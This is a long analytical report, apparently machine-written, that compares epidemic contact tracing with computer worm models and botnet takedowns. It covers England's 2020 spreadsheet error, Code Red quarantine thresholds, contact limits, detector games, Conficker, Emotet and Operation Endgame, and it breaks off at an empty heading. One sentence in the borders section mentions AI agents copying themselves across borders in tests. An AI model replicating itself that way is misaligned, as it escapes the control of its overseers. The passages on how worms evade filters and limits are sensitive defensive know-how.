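That autumn, England's rebuilt tracing system missed thousands of cases because of a file limit that nobody had noticed. Public Health England was sending test results to the tracers in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and cases beyond the last row were lost. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, this happened to 15,841 cases, 15% to 20% of all new cases. These people received their test results as usual, but tracers did not ask them about their contacts until after officials found the error on 3 October. An estimated 48,000 contacts were not warned in time.

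The number of missing cases varied across the country, apparently by chance. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used this as a natural experiment. They had no list of the missing cases, so they compared successive versions of the public statistics and identified 7,242 that had probably been delayed. They then compared 315 districts before and after the error to see whether infections rose more where more cases had gone missing. This design removes the effect of fixed differences between districts, but not of differences in how fast their epidemics were already growing.

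To deal with that, Fetzer and Graeber allowed separate trends for districts at different stages of the epidemic, and matched districts in pairs. Adur and Watford, for example, had very similar epidemics before the error, but Adur had 6.3 delayed cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4. The result also held when they controlled for 55 characteristics of each district and for changes in people's movements. When they applied the same calculation to other dates, only cases from around the days of the error predicted later growth.

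Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the error led to 127,000 to 185,000 additional infections over six weeks, or 23% to 33% of all cases in that time, and to 1,500 to 2,000 additional deaths. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, because infections cross district boundaries and epidemics don't grow linearly. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), estimates that timely tracing reduced subsequent infections by 63% and deaths by 66%.

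Contact tracing also showed signs of overload. Before the error, more than 80% of the people tracers reached heard from them within 24 hours. That share fell to just above 60% and stayed low for three weeks after officials corrected the error. Tracers received the late cases all at once, on top of the extra infections the delay had probably caused.

The main challenge to Fetzer and Graeber's result comes from *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, which compared individual records of the delayed cases with those of 43,742 other cases from the same days. Tracing normally took three days, and the error added another three on average. Among the people whom contacts of the delayed cases met outside their households, 7.9% became infected, against 5.9% in the comparison group. But these people were a minority of all contacts, and overall infection rates were practically the same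 in both groups. The study suggests that Fetzer and Graeber may have measured regional growth that was happening anyway. It also notes that they counted tests taken from 20 to 27 September, which only partly match the missing cases.

The individual records also have weaknesses. They show about 0.18 infected contacts per delayed case, but cases were rising nationally, so each case must have been infecting more than one person on average. That means the records miss more than four in five infections. If the backlog slowed tracing for everyone, comparing delayed cases with others from the same week would also leave out that part of the harm.

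The delay probably caused some extra spread, but 127,000 infections looks too high. Even divided among all 15,841 missing cases, that is about eight extra infections per case within six weeks, from a three-day delay. Reviewers haven't settled the matter. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* rates Fetzer and Graeber's study at moderate risk of bias, better than most of the studies it includes, and gives a 90% interval of 10 to 25 extra infections for each delayed case they identified. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, do not list contact tracing among the measures for which they found even low-certainty evidence of protection.

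### A worm that learns where to look

The spreadsheet lost cases without regard to where people lived. Chen and Ji (2005), in *A Self-Learning Worm Using Importance Scanning*, studied a contest between a defender and a worm that learns where to aim. The worm starts by trying internet addresses at random, then uses the addresses of the machines it has infected to estimate where vulnerable ones are concentrated. The defender can't remove the vulnerable machines but can choose where to put them.

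Divide the addresses into blocks. Let Ωi be the number of addresses in block i, pi the share of all vulnerable machines that are there, and wi the share of the worm's attempts that go there. Chen and Ji measure the worm's efficiency by the average number of attempts it needs to hit a given vulnerable machine:

Y = Ω1p1/w1 + Ω2p2/w2 + …

The worm wants Y to be small and the defender wants it to be large. What one side gains the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. Once the worm has chosen its best response to the defender's placement, Y is

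(√(Ω1p1) + √(Ω2p2) + …)²

A worm that guesses at random needs, on average, as many attempts to find a given vulnerable machine as there are addresses. A worm that knows how the vulnerable machines are distributed can need fewer, unless every block has the same density of them. Suppose there are ten equal blocks, with 91% of the vulnerable machines in one block and 1% in each of the others. A worm that knows this needs only about 34% as many attempts as one that guesses at random. If each block has 10% of the machines, the worm can't do better than random guessing, so the defender should spread the machines evenly.

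The same reasoning applies to the two zones at the start of this section. If defenders could move protection from the covered hosts to the uncovered ones until a case caused 0.7 new cases in either zone, Rc would stay at 0.7 whichever zone the agent targeted.

Chen and Ji collected the addresses of 13,866 web servers in January 2005 and found them heavily concentrated in some blocks of addresses. *Modeling and Defending Against Internet Worm Attacks* (Chen, 2007) reports the same pattern for vulnerable machines in five sets of measurements. Chen and Ji then simulated a worm like Code Red, which spread in 2001, on a network with 360,000 vulnerable machines distributed like the web servers. After the first 10,000 infections, the learning worm took 81 minutes to infect nearly all the rest, while a worm that guessed addresses at random took 271 minutes.

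That comparison also shows that an even placement can achieve little by itself. It would remove the learning worm's roughly threefold speed advantage, but the random worm still infects almost everything in under five hours. Chen notes that the Slammer worm, which chose its targets at random, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes in 2003.

### Old devices and borders

Chen and Ji acknowledge that even placement has an engineering drawback. Internet routing depends on grouping addresses into blocks of different sizes, and scattering similar machines across all the blocks would interfere with that grouping. They suggest even placement mainly for new applications that no one has installed yet.

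Scattering the gaps across networks works poorly for old devices. A hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody can patch has to stay where its owner needs it, and botnets of cheap devices show how many such machines an attacker can find. Even if these devices could be scattered, that would help only against an agent that searches by address. An agent that recognises the type of device would still find them, and every network would now contain some.

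Concentrating old devices may be the better choice if defenders can put a barrier around them, because one such place is easier to guard than a thousand. In the two-zone example, a case among uncovered hosts causes 2.5 infections, so a barrier that prevented more than 60% of these would bring the number below 1. Chen and Ji's game excludes this option because the defender can only place machines, and all the vulnerable machines are alike. If the barrier fails, however, the agent has found the dense block it was looking for.

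Borders are a different problem, because no single defender decides how to distribute protection. Tracers usually have to stop where their authority ends. If the authorities on the two sides don't exchange records, an infection that crosses the border has the same effect as a hidden contact. The earlier formula, Rc = 0.75 + u, then applies with u as the share of infections that cross, and control fails when that share reaches a quarter. Few human outbreaks come near that, since most people mainly meet others who live nearby. Distance matters much less for software, and AI agents have already copied themselves across borders in tests.

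Chen and Ji recommend that defenders in different domains share information, because a monitoring system, like the worm, works best with data on where the vulnerable machines are. Sharing records would restore the lost links but wouldn't give tracers to an authority that has none.

A well-defended country still has a selfish reason to provide them. Suppose its neighbour has no containment, and one in 100 new cases there leads to a case across the border. If the neighbour's outbreak starts from a single case and grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, it exports an average of 15 cases in the eighth generation, more than the tracers in the capacity example can handle. In the fourth generation, the neighbour has only about 39 new cases, and a team of that size could still follow them all.

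## Do models of computer worms deal with adaptation better?

Most models of computer worms don't allow for an attacker who changes tactics, even though a worm, unlike a disease, has an author. Researchers took the early models from epidemiology, and these fix the worm's behaviour in advance, much as tracing models fix the behaviour of a virus. Researchers still apply disease models to cybersecurity, as Mangel (2025) does in the book *Fighting the Virus*. A smaller group of models treats an outbreak as a game between two sides that anticipate each other. These models deal with adaptation only in a narrow form, and much less evidence supports them. The most useful result, a limit on contacts that works without recognising the worm, comes from a model of a worm whose behaviour is fixed, and the limit fails against an agent that chooses its targets well.

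### Viruses on floppy disks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM built the first influential model in 1991, when computer viruses travelled mainly on floppy disks. Each computer exchanges software with ⟨k⟩ others on average. An infected computer infects each of them at a rate β, and its owner finds and removes the virus at a rate δ, after which the computer can catch it again. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the equation for the number of infected computers, η, out of N:

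dη/dt = β⟨k⟩η(1 − η/N) − δη

While infections are rare, an infected computer infects β⟨k⟩/δ others before its owner cleans it. This number is Rc, and the virus dies out if Rc is below 1, meaning β/δ is below 1/⟨k⟩. Above this threshold, the number of infected computers levels off at N(1 − δ/(β⟨k⟩)), which is 60% of all computers when Rc is 2.5.

The threshold agreed fairly well with IBM's observations. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) drew on six years of incidents among several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever turned up in a real incident, and ten viruses caused more than two thirds of the past year's incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses falling below the threshold. The successful viruses took months or years to become common. Their infections grew more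 slowly than exponentially, as the models predict when people exchange software mostly within small groups. These observations support the threshold only loosely, since a virus can also be rare because it hardly ever left the collections of anti-virus researchers.

Kephart and White's threshold works only if computers have roughly equal numbers of contacts. By treating the infections of neighbouring computers as independent, Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a general threshold, 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which computers are linked. Suppose one computer exchanges software with 100 others, which exchange with nobody else. The average number of links is just under 2, so Kephart and White's threshold for β/δ is about 0.5. But λ is 10, so the general threshold is 0.1. A virus with a β/δ of 0.3 should die out according to Kephart and White's threshold, but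 according to the general one it can persist, because the central computer keeps catching it and passing it on.

Neither rule lets the virus respond to anything, which was reasonable for the viruses of the time. White and colleagues concluded that changes in computers had more effect on which viruses were common worldwide than anti-virus software did. The Brain virus, for example, spread when people started their PCs from an infected floppy disk. It had no way to adjust when most PCs switched to starting from a hard disk, and it became rare.

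But people did respond, so δ was not constant in practice. In early 1992 news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March, and many people checked their computers. Reported incidents reached record levels in the two weeks before that date. Most of these incidents involved other viruses, which people found because they were checking. For the next few months there were fewer incidents than before.

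### Fitting Code Red

Worms made the old threshold much less useful. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) point out that a worm spreads many orders of magnitude faster than a floppy-disk virus, while people still clean and patch machines about as slowly as before. The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers within 14 hours on 19 July 2001 by trying internet addresses at random.

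The simplest model of Code Red leaves out cleaning altogether. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of machines that each infected one infects per hour at the start, then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The solution is the logistic curve a = e^(K(t − T))/(1 + e^(K(t − T))), which rises exponentially, passes one half at time T and flattens as the worm runs out of targets. *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, a review by Serazzi and Zanero, shows that curves with a K of 1.6 and 1.8 match the rise in two sets of Code Red data well. At 1.8, owners would have had to clean each machine within about 33 minutes on average to bring Rc below 1. According to Moore and colleagues, it took sixteen days for most owners to fix the weakness that the worm exploited.

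A model in which infected machines are never cleaned can't give the odds of containment, because every worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine. The logistic curve also fits faster worms less well. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm's recorded traffic stopped following the curve after roughly three minutes, probably because it had filled the available network links. Serazzi and Zanero extended the model to networks joined by links of limited capacity. They found that failing links could make the observed attacks level off abruptly while the worm itself only slowed down. Defenders relying on observed traffic might then wrongly think the outbreak had peaked.

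Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added two things that the logistic curve leaves out, human countermeasures and congestion. Their two-factor model divides N vulnerable machines into four groups. S are still open to infection, I are infected, R were infected until their owners cleaned or disconnected them, and Q have had protection since before the worm reached them. The equations are

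dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μS(I + R)

β(t) = β0(1 − I/N)^η

The third equation makes patching speed up as the total number of machines ever infected, I + R, grows and more people hear of the worm. The fourth reduces the infection rate as worm traffic clogs the network. (Here η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm.)

The two-factor model reproduces the fall in the number of machines sending out Code Red during the last hours of 19 July, which the logistic curve can't. It also lowers the estimate of how far the worm had spread. According to Zou and colleagues, Code Red had infected about 60% of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas an earlier logistic fit had implied nearly all of them.

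The good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose five parameters to fit the data after the outbreak. A model with that many adjustable parameters can match one day's curve even if its assumptions are wrong, and Serazzi and Zanero say it is unclear why patching should follow that particular equation. The fitted values imply that an infected machine would at first have infected about 16 others before its owner dealt with it, which suggests the response was far from containing the worm.

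Zou and colleagues also concluded that chance hardly matters, since 100 simulated outbreaks never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. But their simulation removed most of the luck, because the worm chose only among vulnerable machines, so nearly every early attempt succeeded, and the attempts came at almost regular intervals. A simulation by Moore and colleagues is more relevant to the odds of containing a young outbreak, because its worm had to find victims by trying random addresses. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% in the fastest 5% of outbreaks.

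The two-factor model includes defenders' responses to the worm, but not the worm's responses to defenders. It can't even predict changes that the worm's author scheduled in advance, such as Code Red's programmed stop at midnight UTC and restart on 1 August. Zou and colleagues accept that no model of this kind can predict such changes, and that someone has to read the worm's code to discover them.

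### How fast a quarantine must be

Moore and colleagues asked what any system for blocking worm traffic would have to achieve, whatever technology it used. They compared two strategies in simulations of a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 attempts per second from each infected one:

- Under address blocking, every machine refuses all traffic from a machine that defenders know to be infected.
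- Under content filtering, every machine refuses traffic that matches the worm's signature, whoever sends it.

They counted a strategy as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, with 95% certainty. To meet that standard, address blocking had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering could begin as late as two hours after the first.

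The 20 minutes is the same threshold that governs contact tracing. Let r be the number of attempts per second, p the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine, and t the time from a machine's infection until defenders block it. Then

Rc = rpt

There are 2³² addresses, so p is 360,000/2³², or about 1 in 11,930. At 10 attempts per second, Rc reaches 1 after 1,193 seconds, just under 20 minutes. Content filtering allows more time because defenders need to find the worm only once. In two hours a typical outbreak grows about 400-fold but can still have infected well under 1% of vulnerable machines, and the filter then stops every copy at once.

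Faster worms leave defenders less time to react. To keep a worm that made 100 infection attempts per second from infecting more than 10% of machines, defenders had to start blocking addresses within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

These figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also used a more realistic map of the internet, with filtering at the edge of only 75% of customer networks. Even when filtering began two hours after the outbreak started, a worm like Code Red infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

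Small gaps in filtering still let faster worms spread. Filtering by the top 100 providers covered 99.7% of paths between networks and 98.9% of paths between vulnerable machines. Even if the filters came on in less than a second, a worm making 100 attempts per second still reached at least 18% of machines. This is because, by the formula, an infected machine that can use only 1.1% of paths still infects seven or eight others in a day at that speed.

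The worm in these simulations doesn't change, but a footnote in the paper covers one that does. If the worm altered its code so thoroughly that each infected machine needed its own signature, content filtering would work no better than address blocking. Defenders against a worm like Code Red would then have 20 minutes to respond instead of two hours. Serazzi and Zanero doubt that even address blocking, the slower strategy, is practical, because a worldwide system for it isn't realistic.

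Stealth would make containment even harder, because the reaction time includes the time taken to detect the worm. Moore and colleagues set the reaction time independently of the worm's behavior, but a quieter worm would probably lengthen it.

### A limit on contacts

Defenders could limit how many addresses each machine may contact, instead of relying on a quick reaction. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi) works out the limit needed, using the same kind of branching process as the tracing models.

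Suppose each infected machine may contact at most M addresses before someone takes it off the network and checks it. Each contact finds a vulnerable machine with probability p, so the number of new infections has a binomial distribution with mean Mp. This mean is Rc, so the worm is certain to die out if and only if

M ≤ 1/p

For Code Red the limit is 11,930 contacts. For Slammer, with an estimated 120,000 vulnerable machines, it is 35,791.

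Dying out eventually isn't enough if the worm infects half the internet first, so Sellke and colleagues also derived the size of the outbreak. With λ = Mp and I0 machines infected at the start, the probability that the total reaches exactly k is approximately

P(I = k) = [I0/(k(k − I0)!)] (kλ)^(k − I0) e^(−kλ)

The average is I0/(1 − λ), which is the 1/(1 − Rc) rule from the first section. For Code Red with ten machines infected at the start:

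| Contact limit | New infections per machine | Average total | Total in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | at most 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | at most 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | at most 150 |

In 1,000 simulated outbreaks with the limit at 10,000, the totals closely matched the formula. For Slammer, the same limit would have a more than 97% chance of keeping the total below 20.

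The limit would hardly affect ordinary users. Sellke and colleagues looked at 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, in a period without known worm traffic. They found that 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses and only six contacted more than 1,000. The busiest contacted about 4,000, so a monthly limit of 5,000 would not have stopped any of them.

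This rule works against most of the ways an agent defeats tracing. Hiding contacts doesn't help the agent, because defenders don't need to know who infected whom, and they can count connections without a signature for the worm. Spreading slowly doesn't help much either, since the rule limits the total number of contacts rather than their rate. A worm that makes six attempts per second uses up 5,000 contacts in 14 minutes. One that makes an attempt every ten minutes takes five weeks but infects no more machines.

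The rule has three practical weaknesses, however. The first is that it relies on an inspection to recognise the worm. Every machine is inspected thoroughly when it reaches the limit and at the end of each cycle of perhaps a month, and its count then returns to zero. If the inspection misses each infected machine with probability m, independently each time, an infected machine gets 1/(1 − m) allowances on average and Rc is Mp/(1 − m). At a limit of 5,000, the inspection could miss up to 58% of infections before Rc reached 1. But if the inspection never detects the worm's signature, an infected machine gets a new allowance every month for as long as it runs. The rule then only slows the worm down, and the worm making one attempt every ten minutes would still grow by more than 40% a month.

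A compromised machine can't be trusted to keep its own count. Serazzi and Zanero make a similar point about another quarantine scheme, noting that defenders can't trust each machine to quarantine itself. Sellke and colleagues suggest that routers at the edge of a network could count instead, but a router would keep only a combined count for all the machines behind it, which gives less precise control.

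The other difficulty is coverage, and Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may need every machine to take part. Suppose machines without a limit make six attempts per second for a day before their owners clean them, so that each infects about 43 others. If all other machines are limited to 5,000 attempts, Rc reaches 1 when just 1.4% of vulnerable machines have no limit.

An agent that chooses its targets causes a more basic problem, because the whole result depends on p being tiny. Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, describe a worm's infection rate in terms of the number of addresses it searches. If a worm tries fewer addresses that have no machine behind them, p rises. At the time, only about 28.6% of addresses were routable, meaning that traffic could reach them. The limit for a version of Code Red that tried only those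 addresses would be about 3,400 contacts, fewer than the busiest Berkeley machine made in ordinary use.

An agent that examines each target before trying it could make p much higher. The limit is 100 contacts if 1% of its attempts succeed, 10 if 10% succeed, and two if 44% succeed. No machine in normal use could work under a limit of two addresses a month. Moore and colleagues also mention a hypothetical worm that hides within the connections machines already make, which might add no new addresses to the count.

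Sellke and colleagues studied only worms that choose addresses uniformly at random, and left worms with preferred targets to future work. The rule is very effective against the random kind but nearly useless against a worm that chooses its targets well, even if that worm is conspicuous, slow to change and easy to recognise.

### Playing both sides

In all of these models, the modeller has to put in an attacker's response by hand, as a change to p, β or the reaction time. A game model lets the attacker choose, as in the contest over where to place vulnerable machines. Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari (2005) also consider both a quarantine and a worm's measures against it in *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense*.

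Gueye and Walrand (2008), in *Security in Networks*, analyse a game between a worm's designer and the designer of a detector that guards one computer. The worm's designer chooses β, the amount of traffic the worm adds in each short interval while it tries to spread, and the detector's designer chooses a threshold, x. The detector holds back each interval's traffic and measures its volume. If the volume is above x, the detector discards the traffic and the computer is cleaned; otherwise it lets the traffic through.

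The detector can't observe whether the computer is infected, so this is a Bayesian game, in which a player has to act on probabilities because some fact is hidden. Traffic from a clean computer is uniformly distributed between 0 and α, and infection shifts the whole range up by β. High traffic is therefore evidence of a worm, but a busy clean computer can produce as much traffic as a quiet infected one.

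Let μ be the chance that a clean computer becomes infected in an interval, p0 the chance of a false alarm when it is clean, and p1 the chance of detection when it is infected. A false alarm costs the defender 1, and each copy of the worm that gets out costs γ. Over the long run the computer is clean for a share p1/(p1 + μ) of the time, so the defender's average cost per interval is

C = [p0p1 + γβ(1 − p1)μ]/(p1 + μ)

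The detector's designer wants C to be small. The worm's designer wants to maximise the second part, the damage from copies that get out. Take α = 1,000, μ = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and a threshold of 580:

| Traffic added by the worm | Chance of detection per interval | Share of time infected | Copies that get out per interval, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 16% | 7.7 |
| 250 | 67% | 13% | 10.7 |
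| 500 | 92% | 10% | 3.9 |

The worm does best when it adds roughly 250, because it sends little if it adds much less and loses most of what it sends if it adds much more. Against that worm, the detector does best with a threshold of about 580. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium, and Gueye and Walrand report that it is the game's only one.

The equilibrium gives the defender a kind of guarantee that tracing models lack. With the threshold at its equilibrium value, the worm can't do more damage than it does at equilibrium, whatever speed its designer picks. The guarantee depends on the detector holding traffic back until the traffic has been measured. With an ordinary detector, which lets traffic out while still measuring it, the most aggressive worm does the most damage. Holding traffic back causes a short delay for everyone, perhaps 40 milliseconds.

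But minimising cost doesn't necessarily contain an outbreak. Gueye and Walrand describe γ as reflecting how likely a released copy is to infect another computer. If γ were exactly that probability, an infected computer at this equilibrium would infect about 2.5 others before the detector caught it, so the worm would keep spreading even with both sides playing as well as they could. The game itself can't represent this spread, because it has only one computer, and that computer's chance μ of becoming infected doesn't depend on how many others are infected.

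The false alarm rate is also hard to accept. At a threshold of 580, the detector raises an alarm in 42% of the intervals in which the computer is clean. In another of Gueye and Walrand's examples, with μ and γ both at 0.1, the threshold falls to 180 and the false alarm rate rises to 82%. The rates are this high partly because of the assumption that clean traffic is equally likely to have any volume up to the maximum. Real traffic is usually far below its peaks, so a real detector could probably do better, but the equilibrium would also change.

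The attacker also has few options. This worm can change its speed, but it can't change its signature, pick better targets or wait for defenders to lose interest. The model of the trade-off between spread and stealth and the game about where to place machines each give the attacker one different choice. None of the three models covers an agent that can make all of these choices at once.

### Little contact with real outbreaks

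Game models are the least tested. Gueye and Walrand give numerical examples but no outbreak data. The placement game and the stealth model also rest mainly on proofs and simulations.

Game-theoretic models are hard to test against real outbreaks. Researchers can fit a growth curve to Code Red from records of how many machines it infected each hour. To test a game-theoretic model, they would also need to know what the attacker wanted, what the attacker knew about the defence, and what other options the attacker had. One outbreak gives only one example of the attacker's choice, and many choices that look bad in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time. The best evidence would come from a long contest in which both sides made many moves.

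| | Tracing models | Worm models with fixed behaviour | Game models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Nothing; tracers miss contacts by chance | Nothing; the worm's speed and way of choosing targets are set in advance | One or two things, such as speed, visibility or targets |
| What the defender can do | Isolate cases and trace a given share of contacts | Patch, block, filter or limit contacts | Choose the best response to an attacker who anticipates it |
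| What the model predicts | The coverage needed and the chance that an outbreak dies out | The growth curve, the reaction time needed, or the contact limit and outbreak size | Each side's best choice and sometimes the worst damage possible |
| How researchers have tested it | Against outbreak records, where other measures obscure the effect of tracing | By fitting Code Red and Slammer afterwards; quarantine and contact limits mainly in simulation | With numerical examples and simulations, some using real network data |

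## How have botnet takedowns fared against operators who adapt?

Defenders and operators have both made many moves in documented contests over botnets, which are sets of compromised machines that take orders from an operator. Police, companies and researchers have broken up many botnets, sometimes cutting an operator off from more than a million machines in a day. Operators who weren't arrested have often rebuilt, a few within weeks, because the takedown left plenty of vulnerable machines.

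### What a takedown acts on

A botnet takedown attacks the channel through which infected machines receive their orders, whereas contact tracing follows the chain of infection. Every machine in a botnet needs a way to reach its operator, so defenders who control that channel can cut off all the machines at once without knowing which infected which.

| Method | What defenders do | What they need |
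|---|---|---|
| Sinkholing | Redirect machines to a server that defenders run in place of the operator's | The address the machines use, and a registrar, court or network company that can redirect it |
| Advance registration | Register the domain names the machines will look for before the operator does | The rule that generates the names, and the help of every registry involved |
| Server seizure | Take the operator's servers offline or take them over | The servers' location, and a court with authority there |
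| Peer-to-peer disruption | Feed machines false lists of other machines until they talk only to defenders | The way machines exchange and check those lists |
| Remote clean-up | Send machines an order that removes or disables the malware | Control of the channel, an order the machines will accept, and legal permission |
| Arrest | Detain the people who run the botnet | Their names, evidence, and a country willing to act |

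A sinkhole also solves the problem of finding cases, since every machine that reports to it identifies itself. But finding a case doesn't reduce spread unless someone isolates the machine. A machine that defenders find but leave alone still passes on all of its usual infections, so the share a in the formula for Rc is 1, and Rc stays at 2.5 even with 100% tracing coverage.

A takedown that cuts off the operator's servers stops recruitment if those servers look for new victims, but it doesn't change Rc if each machine spreads the infection on its own, as with a worm.

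Remote clean-up removes cases only once, so its effect lasts only if something else keeps the malware from spreading again. If defenders clean 99% of a million infected machines and the malware can still grow by a factor of 2.5 per generation, it will be back to a million machines after about five generations. Even if they clean all but five machines, the chance that all five chains of infection die out is 1%, by the same calculation as for five introductions.

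### Conficker and its domain names

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. It also disabled their software updates and anti-virus protection (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). Each day the infected machines generated 250 domain names from the date and tried to contact them. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to send commands. But researchers who had analysed the code could generate the same names in advance, and a coalition called the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked them first.

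Conficker's author responded within weeks. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, dates the next version to between 19 February and 31 March 2009. It generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than a hundred top-level domains, such as those of individual countries. Infected machines could now also exchange files directly with one another.

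Increasing the number of names from 250 to 50,000 a day made small mistakes by defenders much more serious. If defenders miss one name in a thousand, and the author finds and registers every name they miss, then with 250 names a day the author gets a usable name on about 22% of days. With 50,000, the same error rate leaves about 50 usable names every day. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, so about 39% of machines would reach the author on any given day.

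The official review, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), gives a mixed verdict. The working group thought its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet and its biggest failure was being unable to clean infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. It also failed to identify the author, although Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward. In January 2011, Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reported that millions of machines were still infected.

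The claim of success is a little generous. Nearly everyone interviewed for the review agreed with it, but defenders may not judge their own work well. ICANN's chronology also shows a further version active on infected machines in April 2009, while the blocking was in force, so someone could still reach at least some of them. From May that version removed itself but left the peer-to-peer network in place. The malware's author never used the full botnet for a major attack, probably in large part because of the blocking, though the worldwide attention may also have made using it too risky.

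To stay successful, the defenders also had to block new names every day for as long as the infected machines kept looking for them.

### GameOver Zeus and Emotet

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, relied mainly on a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines kept lists of other infected machines and passed commands along. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners put false entries into those lists until the machines connected only to the defenders' servers. They also blocked the domain names the botnet used as a fallback. The US government estimated at the time that the malware was on 500,000 to one million computers. About six weeks later it reported that nearly all the active infected computers were out of the operators' control and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%.

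By then a successor had appeared that had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names, which defenders already knew how to block. It never came close to the size of the original. The takedown is one of the more lasting on record, even though the botnet had no single command server and police never caught the man whom the United States charged with running it. It seems to have worked because defenders took the main channel and the fallback at the same time, so the operators could not send their machines a repaired version.

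Emotet, by contrast, recovered from its takedown. The botnet spread through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected, more than 1.6 million of them between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police in several countries took over its servers. German police then used Emotet's own update channel to send infected machines a module that removed the malware on 25 April. This was about as thorough as a takedown can be, but Emotet returned in November, installed on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines.

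The clean-up worked on the machines it reached, but Emotet's operators didn't need those machines because they could rebuild the botnet from machines that another group controlled.

### Operation Endgame

Police have since turned to repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame is a series of international actions against malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes the first round, in May 2024, as the largest operation ever against botnets. A second round, in May 2025, took down more than 300 servers and produced 20 international arrest warrants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports that the November 2025 round hit more than 1,025 servers and that Greek police arrested the suspected main operator of one of the three targets.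 By then, DanaBot had resurfaced after being taken down in an earlier round, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

StealC is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals, who each run their own servers. LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame* reports that the security company ESET found 73 separate clusters of StealC activity, so no single seizure could have disabled them all.

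Investigators looked for what the clusters had in common. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) describes how researchers found a weakness in the control panel that StealC's customers used. They also extracted server addresses and keys from many copies of the malware, and built a program that imitated an infected machine to see what the servers would send it. Microsoft's investigators, with help from AI, found that StealC and a second program, Amadey, used the same infrastructure, although different criminals had written them.

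In June 2026 authorities and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, and froze cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists eight countries that took part. Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May alone, and it cut criminals off from just over 18,000, about 13% of that number. Centrum.cz's *Vyšetřovatelé smazali ze sítě tři nejnebezpečnější viry světa* notes that the operation did not try to delete the malware and that police announced no arrests in this round.

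StealC's operators changed their infrastructure and started again, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. Much of the new infrastructure was at one hosting company known for tolerating criminals, and German and Dutch police shut it down in late October. In November, less than five months after the first action, investigators dismantled another 102 StealC servers. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) gives a total of 235 servers and 257 domains for the November round, which also targeted the malware kits CastleRAT and Gootloader.

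Since 2024, Endgame has disrupted 17 kinds of malware, produced 47 arrest warrants, and seized or frozen more than €270 million. These totals measure the defenders' effort and are a poor guide to how many machines remain infected. Infection counts also differ widely. The US Department of Justice says Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers, while German authorities say it infected millions. Nobody can judge from such figures whether a takedown removed most of a botnet or a small part of it.

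Repeated action may still be worthwhile if rebuilding costs the operators more than the action costs the police. StealC's operators lost two sets of servers and a host in five months. A fast police response may not make them give up, but it shortens the time they have to earn money from each rebuilt network.

### Kimwolf, before and after the seizure

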